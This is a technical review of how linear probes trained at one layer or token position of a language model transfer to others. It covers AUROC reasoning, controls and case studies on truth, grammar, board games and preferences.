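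The table also shows why a transfer score means little in isolation. A score of 0.86 can come from a separation of 3 at an angle of 60°, or from a separation of 1.5 at no angle at all. Training a new probe at the test site tells them apart, since it would score 0.98 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. Under the assumptions of the formula, the two scores even give an estimate of the angle. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of Φ,

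cos θ = Φ⁻¹(transfer AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(same-site AUROC)

For 0.86 and 0.98 this gives 1.08 / 2.05 = 0.53, or about 58°. The small error comes from rounding.

Each cell of the matrix should therefore be compared with the diagonal cell in its column. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The study concludes that the models did represent correctness on HaluEval, but in a different orientation from the one the TruthfulQA probes had learned.

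Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind across token positions in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had three small models answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained nonlinear probes at the added word to detect whether it was the right verdict. They then applied these probes at the end of the answer, with no word added. Transfer was well above chance in Gemma-2-2b, near chance in Llama-3.2-3b and not significant in Qwen-2.5-3b. Separate probes trained at the end of the answer scored 0.77, 0.75 and 0.62 respectively. Correctness was therefore clearly decodable there in Llama, so missing information can't explain the failed transfer, while in Qwen the signal there was weak. The labels also changed with the position, from whether the added word fits the answer to whether the answer is correct,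 so the failure in Llama need not mean that the position itself changed how the model encodes correctness.

### Centering and the shape of the noise

A probe's cut-off may be wrong when the probe is applied at a different site, and the Greek study contains an extreme case. Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 to tell the usual word order from a less common one, then tested it on earlier layers. In the layers where transfer was significantly below chance, the probe labelled nearly all sentences as having the usual order, including 99.3% of those with the less common order and 98.0% of those with the usual order. A shift of all the activations in one direction would be enough to produce those figures. The AUROC below 0.5 and a change of sign in the probes' weights around layer 22 are better evidence that the code reversed.

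Subtracting each site's average activation over the training sentences removes such shifts. This centering does not change the AUROC of a linear probe tested at a single site, but it matters when the test set mixes several positions or prompts, when the researcher reports accuracy, or when the probe is nonlinear. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) points out that centering can also affect training, because some logistic regression software penalizes the constant b along with the weights.

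The shape of the noise is a harder problem because it can ruin a probe's transfer between sites even when the truth direction stays the same. Suppose an activation has two entries, and at both sites the true and false averages differ by 1 in the first entry only. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1. At site A, the noise in the two entries has a correlation of 0.9, so the best linear probe subtracts 0.9 times the second entry from the first to cancel much of the noise. At site B, the correlation is −0.9, so the same subtraction increases the noise.

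| Probe | AUROC at A | AUROC at B |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe for A | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Best probe for B | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The two best probes score high on the diagonal and low elsewhere, which is the pattern a changing code would produce. The difference of means gives the same score everywhere, because the difference between true and false has not changed. Real models have the conditions for this problem. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in Pythia 12B, the covariances of the activations at two sites differ more when more layers separate them.

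One remedy is to build the matrix twice, once with logistic regression and once with the difference of means. If only the logistic regression matrix has a narrow diagonal, the noise is the likely cause. Alpman and Altun studied a related trade-off between how well a probe works on the model it was trained on and how well it transfers to another. They moved probes between six language models and varied how much each probe accounted for the noise. On TruthfulQA, the last step to a pure difference of means lowered the AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on the new model from 0.81 to 0.82.

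### Splits, shuffled labels and what the text gives away

As with brain recordings, the probe must be tested on sentences it was not trained on, for every pair of sites. Neighboring layers overlap even more than neighboring moments, since the vector at layer 11 is the vector at layer 10 plus one layer's output. A probe that memorizes its training sentences at layer 10 would classify most of them correctly at layer 11.

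Matched sentences should also stay in the same fold, with both used for training or both for testing. If "Paris is in France" is in the training set and "Paris is in Japan" is in the test set, a probe with thousands of weights can learn that sentences about Paris are true and give the false one a high score. If this happens with many pairs, the AUROC can fall below 0.5 without any reversal inside the model. All sampled answers to the same question should likewise stay in one fold. Bhandari and colleagues split their data by question for this reason, as did Alpman and Altun on TruthfulQA.

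Even a careful split can leave misleading reversals. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to distinguish the roles in word pairs such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, then tested them on a held-out pair, driver and passenger. At the last token of the sentence, accuracy on the residual stream was 0.283, well below chance. At the word itself, probes did transfer to new pairs. The paper attributes the reversal to the probing setup, because the same pattern appeared in every kind of activation tested. An inverted cell is therefore a reason to repeat the experiment with different sentences before interpreting it.

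Shuffling the labels shows what scores the whole procedure gives when there is nothing to find. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) includes a simple version, in which probes trained on the real labels reached 99.2% accuracy at layer 26, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50% at every layer. With matched sentences, the shuffle should swap labels within pairs to preserve the structure of the data. The test should also be two-sided, so that it detects unusually low scores as well as high ones. Bhandari and colleagues compared each AUROC with 1,000 shuffles but counted only shuffled scores at or above the observed one, so their "not significant" results could in principle include inverted transfer. Zacharopoulos and colleagues used a two-sided test.

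Shuffling cannot detect a real correlation between the labels and the wording. For that, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the label, and the ceiling is how well the full input does. A probe's score then becomes the share of the gap that it covers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

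Garg tested this on small transformers that estimate an average effect from several imaginary studies. On a new kind of data, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information, not because the model's representation had become worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe covered 82% of the gap between them, compared with 78% on the original data. When Garg applied a floor based on the text alone to four well-known probing studies, one of them on truth, some of the claims held up and the wording largely explained others.

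In a transfer matrix, the same-site score is a practical but not strict ceiling for each column, since a probe trained where the signal is clear can occasionally do better than one trained on noisy activations at the test site.

### Mapping one site onto another

If a probe does not transfer although truth is decodable at both sites, the model may have changed the format of everything in the vector, or of truth in particular. A learned map between the sites can tell these apart. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) describes how to fit one. Run many ordinary texts through the model, record the vectors at layers l and l′, and find the matrix A that minimizes

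Σ |A · h(l) − h(l′)|²

The researcher then applies the probe from layer l′ to the mapped vectors A · h(l), where A was fitted without truth labels. If the map restores the probe's performance, the truth direction has changed along with the rest of the vector, and the information is still present in a different format. If the map does not restore performance but a new probe trained at layer l works, the truth direction may have changed differently from the rest of the vector, or the two probes may rely on different properties that both correlate with truth. If a new probe also fails at one of the sites, truth-related information is either absent there or not in linear form.

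A map should be trained to reproduce the other layer's activations, not the model's output. The tuned lens, which learns one map per layer, trains its maps to reproduce the model's final prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that it therefore shows what the model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing at that layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats both the tuned lens and *Jump to Conclusions* as learned linear corrections for drift between layers, but their targets differ, which matters for this control.

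A map can also fit activations well and still distort a probe. Alpman and Altun found that flexible maps between models, including regression and neural networks, reproduced the new model's activations more accurately than a plain rotation did, but probes transferred less well through them. The flexible maps shrink some directions much more than others, which distorts the probe. The same could happen between layers, because regression would favor directions in which activations vary a lot, and truth may not lie along those directions. If a regression map fails to restore a probe, a rotation is worth trying before concluding that the failure has to do with truth.

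### The dispute over shared truth directions

All of these tests rely on the probe having the same task at both sites. If the kind of sentence changes along with the layer, either change could cause a failure. Researchers disagree about how much the kind of sentence matters.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that every task has its own truth direction. They trained logistic regression probes to predict whether answers were correct on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred among the factual recall datasets but mostly failed elsewhere, for instance between general knowledge and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

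In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others but failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUROC of about 0.55). However, one probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The team concludes that poor transfer between two tasks does not rule out a general direction, since training on a single task may fail to find it.

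The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all their datasets at once, and it performed only slightly worse than the specialized probes. They interpreted this differently, because the sum of the seven separate probes worked about equally well. The sum of seven directions of equal length at right angles to each other has a cosine of 1/√7 ≈ 0.38 with each of them. By the formula above, with d′ = 6, this gives an AUROC of 0.95 on every task. A probe that succeeds on all the tasks it was trained on may therefore be a sum of unrelated directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their discussion.

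A better test is to train on several tasks and test on one that was left out. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance dropped substantially on all seven datasets. A probe they built for the missing task by combining the other six tasks' probes also did worse than a specialized probe. *The Confidence Manifold* reports more success. Training on three datasets and testing on another raised the AUROC by 23 to 42 points compared with training on TruthfulQA alone, in the three models for which it gives figures. Some of what probes learn is therefore shared, at least among question-answering datasets, but nobody has shown that a single direction works for every kind of truth. The labels also differ, since Azizian and colleagues studied whether a model's own answers were correct, while most of the data in *The Confidence Manifold* consisted of statements written in advance.

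Both sides agree that changing the task can change the direction, and this can happen even with very similar sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones at the same layer. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both. A researcher who trained a probe on plain statements at layer 20 and tested it on negated ones at layer 6 could therefore mistake a reversal caused by negation for a change between layers.

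The truth direction can also depend on the prompt. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's truth directions when it was told to be honest and when it was told to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel in early layers and nearly opposite in late ones, although true and false statements remained separable under both prompts.

After building a matrix for one task, a researcher can deliberately change the context. King and Dehaene suggested training classifiers in one condition and testing them at all times in another. If a longer prompt delayed the same computation in a language model by four layers, the high scores would lie four layers away from the diagonal. Comparing only matching layers could miss the similarity.

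### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60° apart, and a probe can still score 0.98 at that angle if the classes are far enough apart. Azizian and colleagues nevertheless describe cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) also reports low cosines, between −0.15 and 0.15, among the correctness directions for three multiple-choice tests in two small models. Even so, the direction from one science test beat the model's own answer probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points on related subjects in another test.

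Part of the explanation is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ in all the remaining dimensions with hardly any effect on their scores. The Mahalanobis cosine takes this into account by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

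cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of all the test data, with both classes together. For example, if the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 1 and 0.01, the ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09) = 0.83, because the activations barely vary in the entry where the probes' weights have opposite signs.

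Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared each transferred probe with one trained on the test domain. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the analysis in other models, at other layers and with topics other than truth, and R² never fell below 0.93. They explain that the relationship is nearly linear because AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine both depend on the signal-to-noise ratio of the probe's scores, and their curves have similar shapes.

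The fit is worse with difference-of-means probes (R² = 0.79) and when Σ leaves out the difference between the classes (0.83). The proof also assumes balanced classes that are far apart. The measured separation along the best direction ranged from 22 to 2,725, far above the 3 and 6 of the worked example. These measured separations are probably too high, because they come from the same half of the data as the probes and some datasets had fewer examples than dimensions.

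The measure requires labelled data from the test domain, which would also be enough to compute the AUROC directly. Its high R² shows that the geometry of the probes accounts for the pattern of transfer, but does not explain why the model represents truth that way. Both studies also compared datasets within one layer, so it is an open question whether the relationship is equally close between layers or token positions. For a transfer matrix, the natural choice for Σ is the covariance at the test site.

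### Patterns, possible readings and tests

| Pattern in the matrix | Possible readings | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer matches a high same-site score | Same direction at both sites; or different directions with a large separation between classes | Compare the directions with the Mahalanobis cosine; repeat with harder sentences, where scores are further from 1 |
| One probe works across many layers at one position | Later layers use the signal; or it is left over from an earlier layer | Change or remove the signal at a later layer and see whether the output changes |
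| Transfer near 0.5, same-site score high | The truth direction changed; the noise changed; or the probes rely on different correlates of truth | Use difference-of-means probes; map one site onto the other; test on sentences where the correlates come apart |
| Transfer and same-site score both near 0.5 | No information at the test site; or information in nonlinear form | Train a nonlinear probe there; probe earlier positions, which attention can still read |
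| Transfer well below 0.5 | The direction reversed; the label changed its meaning; or the split separated matched sentences | Keep matched sentences together; shuffle labels within pairs; repeat with new sentences and a fixed task |
| Transfer works in one direction only | Different signal strength; or one site has an extra component that the other lacks | Compare both transfer scores with both same-site scores; repeat with more training data |
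| Transfer between distant positions but not those in between | Attention copied the signal; or the model computed it again | Block attention between the two positions and test the probe again |
| Broad, blurred transfer across positions | A stable code; or positions with different roles in the same column | Align the positions by role and rebuild the matrix |

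## Transfer tests on properties other than truth

Researchers have built transfer matrices for several properties that are easier to control than truth. In grammar and board games, simple rules determine the correct label at every token position, so researchers can often find out why a probe fails or ranks items in reverse order.

### Grammatical number in a recurrent network

An early example is *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), which studied an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network common before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. It can't look back at earlier words, so any information used later has to stay in that memory.

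In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. A noun like "cars", which differs in number from the subject, is called an attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues collected sentences with five words between subject and verb and an attractor three words after the subject. At each word, they trained a probe on the network's memory to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural, and tested it at all the other words. They made one matrix of the results for sentences where the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and another for sentences where the wrong form had the higher probability.

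When the network was right, probes tested at the same position they were trained on had high accuracy, with a slight dip at the attractor. Probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb transferred well to each other's positions, but transfer to or from the subject or the verb was poor. The team concluded that the network first stores number in a short-lived form and then in a more stable one.

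When the network was wrong, the probe's accuracy was lower from the start, before any attractor had appeared, and it fell below chance in the two steps after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues describe the memory as no longer containing information about number at that point, but missing information would give accuracy at chance, not below it. If the memory held the attractor's number instead of the subject's, a probe could decode that number correctly and still disagree with the label.

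Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found support for this explanation in a later study of the same network, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They switched off each of the network's 1,300 units in turn. Only two units, when switched off, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences. Switching off one of these lowered accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy" from 92.0% to 48.0%. The team then trained probes at the subject and tested them at every other word, using only sentences whose two nouns differed in number. Probes on either unit kept a high AUROC throughout. A probe on all the other units fell to an AUROC of zero around the second noun, because these units hold the number of the most recent noun.

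The direction for "plural" stayed the same, but the units now encoded the number of the second noun, which in these sentences was always the opposite of the first noun's. If half of the sentences had contained two nouns of the same number, the probe would have scored about 0.5 at the second noun, and the information would have seemed lost.

The same could happen with truth in a text that contains several statements. Suppose a probe trained at the end of the first statement responds to the truth of the most recent statement. At the end of the second statement, its AUROC for the truth of the first will be near 0 if exactly one of the two is true in every text, near 0.5 if their truth is independent, and near 1 if they are always both true or both false. Researchers can avoid this confusion by varying the two labels independently and scoring the probe against each.

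Giulianelli and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information their probes detect. Right after the subject, they slightly adjusted the network's state to move the probes' predictions towards the correct grammatical number, then let it process the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on 41 natural sentences, a gain of only three sentences. On 369 nonsense variants it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, which is stronger evidence.

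### A label that reverses with every move

*Shared neural codes of recognition memory* describes below-chance transfer as common in brain decoding and still unexplained. Researchers did find a cause of below-chance transfer in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The model receives only the list of moves and learns to predict which moves are legal next.

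In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read the state of each square on an Othello board. Accuracy never exceeded 75% when the labels were black, white and empty, but it reached 99.6% when they were mine, yours and empty, defined relative to the current player.

The current player changes with every move, so the direction for "mine" means black at one move and white at the next. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports that a probe for "black" trained only on odd or only on even moves is nearly perfect on those moves, and works reasonably well on the others if its output is flipped. A transfer matrix for "black" across positions would therefore show a checkerboard of high and inverted scores, while the scores for "mine" would be high throughout.

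A probe trained on all moves at once can't learn "black" in this way, because the two halves of its training data contradict each other. Garg found that a probe of this kind added nothing to the accuracy of predicting each disc's color from who placed it, ignoring all flips, so its 75% accuracy doesn't show that the model represents the colors even roughly. With the relative labels, the probe added 18 percentage points.

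Inverted transfer between two positions is a reason to look for a different label that makes all the scores high. If a researcher finds one, it shows what the model represents, and there is no longer a need to assume that the model's encoding reverses between the positions.

### Shifted thresholds and reversed directions

A probe can also mislabel items at a new site because all its scores have shifted to one side of the threshold. Suppose a truth probe gives true statements an average score of 1 and false ones an average of −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class and a threshold of zero. The table shows what happens at a new site if every score rises by 3, the separation between the classes reverses or disappears, or these changes are combined.

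| Change at the new site | True statements labelled true | False statements labelled true | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Shift | 100% | 98% | 51% | 0.92 |
| Reversal | 16% | 84% | 16% | 0.08 |
| Shift and reversal | 98% | 100% | 49% | 0.08 |
| Shift and no signal | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.50 |

The three cases with a shift have nearly the same accuracy, and only the AUROC tells them apart.

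Zacharopoulos and colleagues studied Greek word order using sentences like "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". In Greek, the subject of the relative clause can come before its verb, which is the usual (canonical) order, or after it, with the same words and meaning. The main experiment used 128 such sentences and a Greek version of Llama-3.1-8B. Word order was easiest to decode in the middle layers, and decoding accuracy fell towards chance in the last ones. Probes trained in layers 5 to 19 transferred to most of that range. The probe from layers 20 to 31 labelled nearly all sentences in early layers as canonical and scored below chance there.

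The team concludes that late layers recode word order towards the canonical form. A main piece of its evidence is that the probe mislabelled 99.3% of non-canonical sentences. But this figure and the 98.0% of canonical sentences labelled correctly show only which side of one threshold the sentences fall on. They are compatible with any AUROC from about 0.01 to 0.98, depending on how the probe ranks the sentences within each side. The team also argues that a mismatched probe would make noisy errors rather than nearly uniform ones, but a shifted threshold also produces uniform errors.

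The AUROC below 0.5 suggests a reversal, and the team found the same pattern with 1,024 sentences and in two related models. But a reversal is symmetric, so it means that the two word orders have swapped sides, not that one has moved towards the other. The claim about the canonical form therefore depends on the percentages, which a shift could explain.

It is also unclear what reversed. The probes did not use the activations themselves. For each sentence and layer, the team reduced them to four summary statistics: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. These can reverse while the direction that separates the word orders stays the same. Suppose the activations consist of two values, and canonical order adds (1, −1) to some background while the other order subtracts it:

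| Background | Canonical | Non-canonical | Variance, canonical | Variance, non-canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | (3, −3) | (1, −1) | 9 | 1 |
| (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−3, 3) | 1 | 9 |

A linear probe on the values, with weights (1, −1), ranks canonical sentences higher in both rows. A probe on the variance ranks them higher in one row and lower in the other. Statistics can also fail to show a real change, because the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of a vector's entries would stay the same if the values moved to entirely different entries, even though the direction would change completely.

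The study therefore supports a reversal only in how word order relates to the overall distribution of activations. The probe weights change sign around layer 22, but they are weights on the four statistics, so they don't show whether a direction in the residual stream also reverses. Repeating the analysis with full activation vectors would show this.

If it does, a further comparison can show whether the reversal is complete. A probe that points in exactly the opposite direction should score one minus the AUROC of a probe trained at the test site. King and colleagues used a similar comparison to conclude that the reversal in their experiment with unexpected sounds was only partial. Their reference was the score at the training time, but the score at the test time is safer because the signal may be weaker there.

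### Lost calibration in a Sudoku model

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each puzzle is a text in which most tokens place a digit in a cell. The clues come first, then a marker, then the steps of the solution. The model solves 97.5% of new puzzles.

The team trained 243 probes at the marker, one for each combination of a digit with a row, column or 3 × 3 box. Each probe predicts whether the digit already appears there. These probes had perfect accuracy in the middle layers, while probes for the digit in a single cell reached only about 80%. As in Othello, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of label.

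In the matrix across layers, probes from layers 1 to 3 failed in all later layers, while probes from layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly among themselves. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the representation is absent until layer 4. But they scored this matrix by exact match, which counts a digit as correct only if the answers for all 27 rows, columns and boxes are right. If each answer were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, exact match would be only 0.97²⁷, or 44%. Exact match also depends on the cutoff applied to the scores, so a shift in the scores could contribute to the abrupt change at layer 4. Their interventions are also hard to reconcile with an absent representation, because changing the activations along the probe directions altered the model's top prediction in at least 95% of cases at every layer.

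The team then applied the probes from the marker, unchanged, to each later step of the solution. Exact match fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled up, but AUROC stayed at about 1.0 for probes from layers 4 to 7 and dipped only to 0.98 for those from layer 8. The probes still ranked the cases correctly, but they had lost their calibration, so their decision threshold was in the wrong place.

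Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute this to the growing share of digits that are already present, but the scores must also have shifted. If the scores for "present" and "absent" had stayed the same, a threshold that separated them perfectly would still do so as one group grew. At layer 8, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities approached 1.0 by the end, so those probes gave high probability to the wrong label in nearly every case, even though they ranked the cases almost perfectly.

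A truth probe that monitors a long text could fail in the same way, and subtracting the average activation at each position would not always help. If true statements score 1 and false ones −1, but 95% of the statements at some position are true, the average score is 0.9, and centering lowers the score of true statements to 0.1. A little noise would then push many of them below zero. A better method is to keep the probe's direction and refit only its constant on a few labelled examples from the new position. If this restores accuracy, the direction still works at that position and only the constant was wrong.

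The Sudoku results show that the old directions remain usable throughout the solution. This is weaker than the team's claim that the representation is structurally invariant, because an old direction can still give an AUROC near 1 even if the direction has changed, provided the classes are far enough apart. Comparing the old directions with those of new probes trained at later steps would test the claim.

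The Sudoku texts are also unusual in keeping the same format throughout. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that probes for an injected signal in randomly initialized networks were 20.6 to 28.9% accurate on new text with numbered sentences, but only 11.1 to 12.2% accurate on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortened the text and moved every later token, so the changes in format and position could both have contributed to the drop.

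### Two blocks of layers for preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and let it choose which task in each pair to do. They used its choices to calculate a score for how strongly it prefers each task. They then trained linear probes to predict this score from the activation at the token that closes the user's message, and tested the probes across layers.

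The measure of success was the correlation between predicted and actual preference scores. Like AUROC, this does not change if all predictions shift by the same amount, so lost calibration can't explain a failed transfer. Probes tested at the same site where they were trained already reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2 and peaked at 0.825 at layer 32. The probes fell into an early group, from layers 2 to 17, and a late group, from layers 29 to 59. Within the late group, transferred probes did nearly as well as probes trained at the test layer. Between the groups, transfer was poor and the probes' directions were close to orthogonal.

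The transfer scores are the main evidence for two groups of layers, because the low cosines alone would not be enough to show this. Probes for different personas set by the prompt, such as a mathematician or a villain, had an average cosine of only 0.09 but still transferred between personas.

The poor transfer could mean that the model changes how it represents preference around the middle of the network. The early probes could also be reading something else that helps predict the model's choices, such as the topic of the task. An experiment at layer 32 makes this plausible. The team repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder. After the first removal, the new probes still predicted preferences almost as well on familiar topics but largely failed on new ones. If the early probes are like these replacements, transfer is poor because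 they read topic while the later probes read preference, not because the model represents preference in two ways. Testing every layer on topics left out of training would help distinguish the two explanations. The same control would be useful for truth, where early probes may pick up wording that correlates with the label.

In the late block, information can also stay readable at a token long after it has stopped affecting the model's choice there. Gilg and colleagues replaced the activation at the closing token with one from a run in which the two tasks appeared in the opposite order. At layers 28 to 34, this changed the model's choice in more than half of the cases. From layer 35 onwards, it had almost no effect, although probes at that token continued to work up to layer 59.

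The preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained without truth labels. The average scores of the two classes differed by about 1.9 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores are Gaussian. A probe trained on truth labels might likewise partly detect which statements the model prefers to make. Testing on true statements the model prefers not to make and false statements it prefers to make would help distinguish the two properties.

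## Truth across layers

In Gemma-3-27B, preference probes fell into two groups, one from early layers and one from late layers, and transferred poorly between them. Truth probes show a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B, where those from early layers rank negated statements in the wrong order and those from later layers rank them correctly. Most studies probe the last token of the statement, and keeping the position fixed isolates the effect of depth.

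### The depth at which truth becomes readable

The broadest comparison is *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi trained linear probes on the final full stop of each statement, at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine sets of true and false statements. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

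| Task | Example | Where truth is readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| One negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | A statement that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Counting among two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers |
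| Counting among five cities, or among six in two countries | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | Late layers, and less well |
| Arithmetic with one, two or three operations | "37 + 15 = 52." | Late layers, less well with more operations |

At layer 12, simple facts are almost perfectly separable, but the probe for one-step arithmetic has an AUROC of only about 0.65. A researcher who probed only that layer might conclude that the model doesn't represent whether sums are correct, although it does in later layers.

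Statements that involve counting among two cities behave like simple facts, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, the AUROC fell from nearly 1.0 to roughly 0.8, and it hardly fell further with four or five. The need to count therefore seems to matter more than the length of the list. However, the harder statements are also generally longer, and the team did not check whether the models could answer the questions themselves, so the lower AUROC may mean that the model often gets the count wrong.

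The late signal for arithmetic is partly the same as the one for facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the first three tasks in the table. A probe trained on counting among two cities scored 0.57 on counting among five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task.

### Matching comes before negation

Probes trained on plain city sentences score near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, then work on both in the middle layers. Four sentences show what the early probes could be detecting:

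| Sentence | City and country match? | Contains "not"? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes | Yes |

In sentences without negation, a statement is true exactly when the city and the country match, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect matches. It would then almost always score false negated sentences, such as "Paris is not in France", above true ones, such as "Paris is not in Japan".

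Poulis and colleagues say the early probes mainly capture polarity, meaning whether a sentence is negated. But a probe that detected only the word "not" would give all negated sentences similar scores, so its AUROC on them would be near 0.5. A match signal explains the reversal better. Similarly, the Othello probes reversed because the model had encoded "mine" and "yours" while the labels were black and white.

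A sentence is true when it has either a match or a negation but not both, so the model has to combine the two to represent truth. A linear probe cannot do this from separate signals for "match" and "not". If one direction separates true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences, an earlier step in the model must already have combined the signals.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the two signals as separate directions. They recorded activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B for six topics, each with plain and negated statements, and modelled each activation as

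a = μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both plain and negated statements. The polarity-dependent direction t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. In city sentences, τ · p is +1 whenever the city and country match, so t_P is the direction of the match signal.

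The team estimated both directions by least squares on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction classified plain and negated statements well, while the polarity-dependent direction misclassified nearly all negated statements. The two main components of the data closely matched these directions and together explained just over 60% of the truth-related variance. Adding statements with "and" or "or" revealed no third component of similar size. Some of the remaining variance is specific to each topic, since the team could still separate true from false city sentences after removing both directions.

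The distinction also helps detect lies. A classifier built on t_G distinguished clear lies from honest replies in role-play scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

### Why layer 12 may show a transition

In this model, the difference between true and false is proportional to t_G + t_P for plain sentences and to t_G − t_P for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine between the two differences is

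cos θ = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

A probe trained on plain sentences should therefore rank negated sentences backwards when t_P is longer, score at chance when the two are equally long, and work when t_G is longer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. These shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths, so they give an estimate of the cosine:

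| Layer | Share of t_P | Share of t_G | Estimated cosine | Expected transfer to negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.58 | Inverted |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | Near chance |
| 16 | Smaller than t_G | Larger than t_P | Above 0 | Above chance |

If the classes are well separated (d′ = 6), a cosine of −0.58 gives an AUROC of about 0.01, which fits the scores near 0 in the early layers. The estimate for layer 12 fits the earlier study, where the direction learned from plain statements failed to separate true negated statements from false ones.

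Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth. Bürger and colleagues' method of choosing a layer makes this conclusion more plausible. They chose layer 12 because it had the largest distance between true and false statements relative to the spread within each class. In a set of only plain or only negated statements, both signals add to that distance, so this criterion tends to select layers where both are strong.

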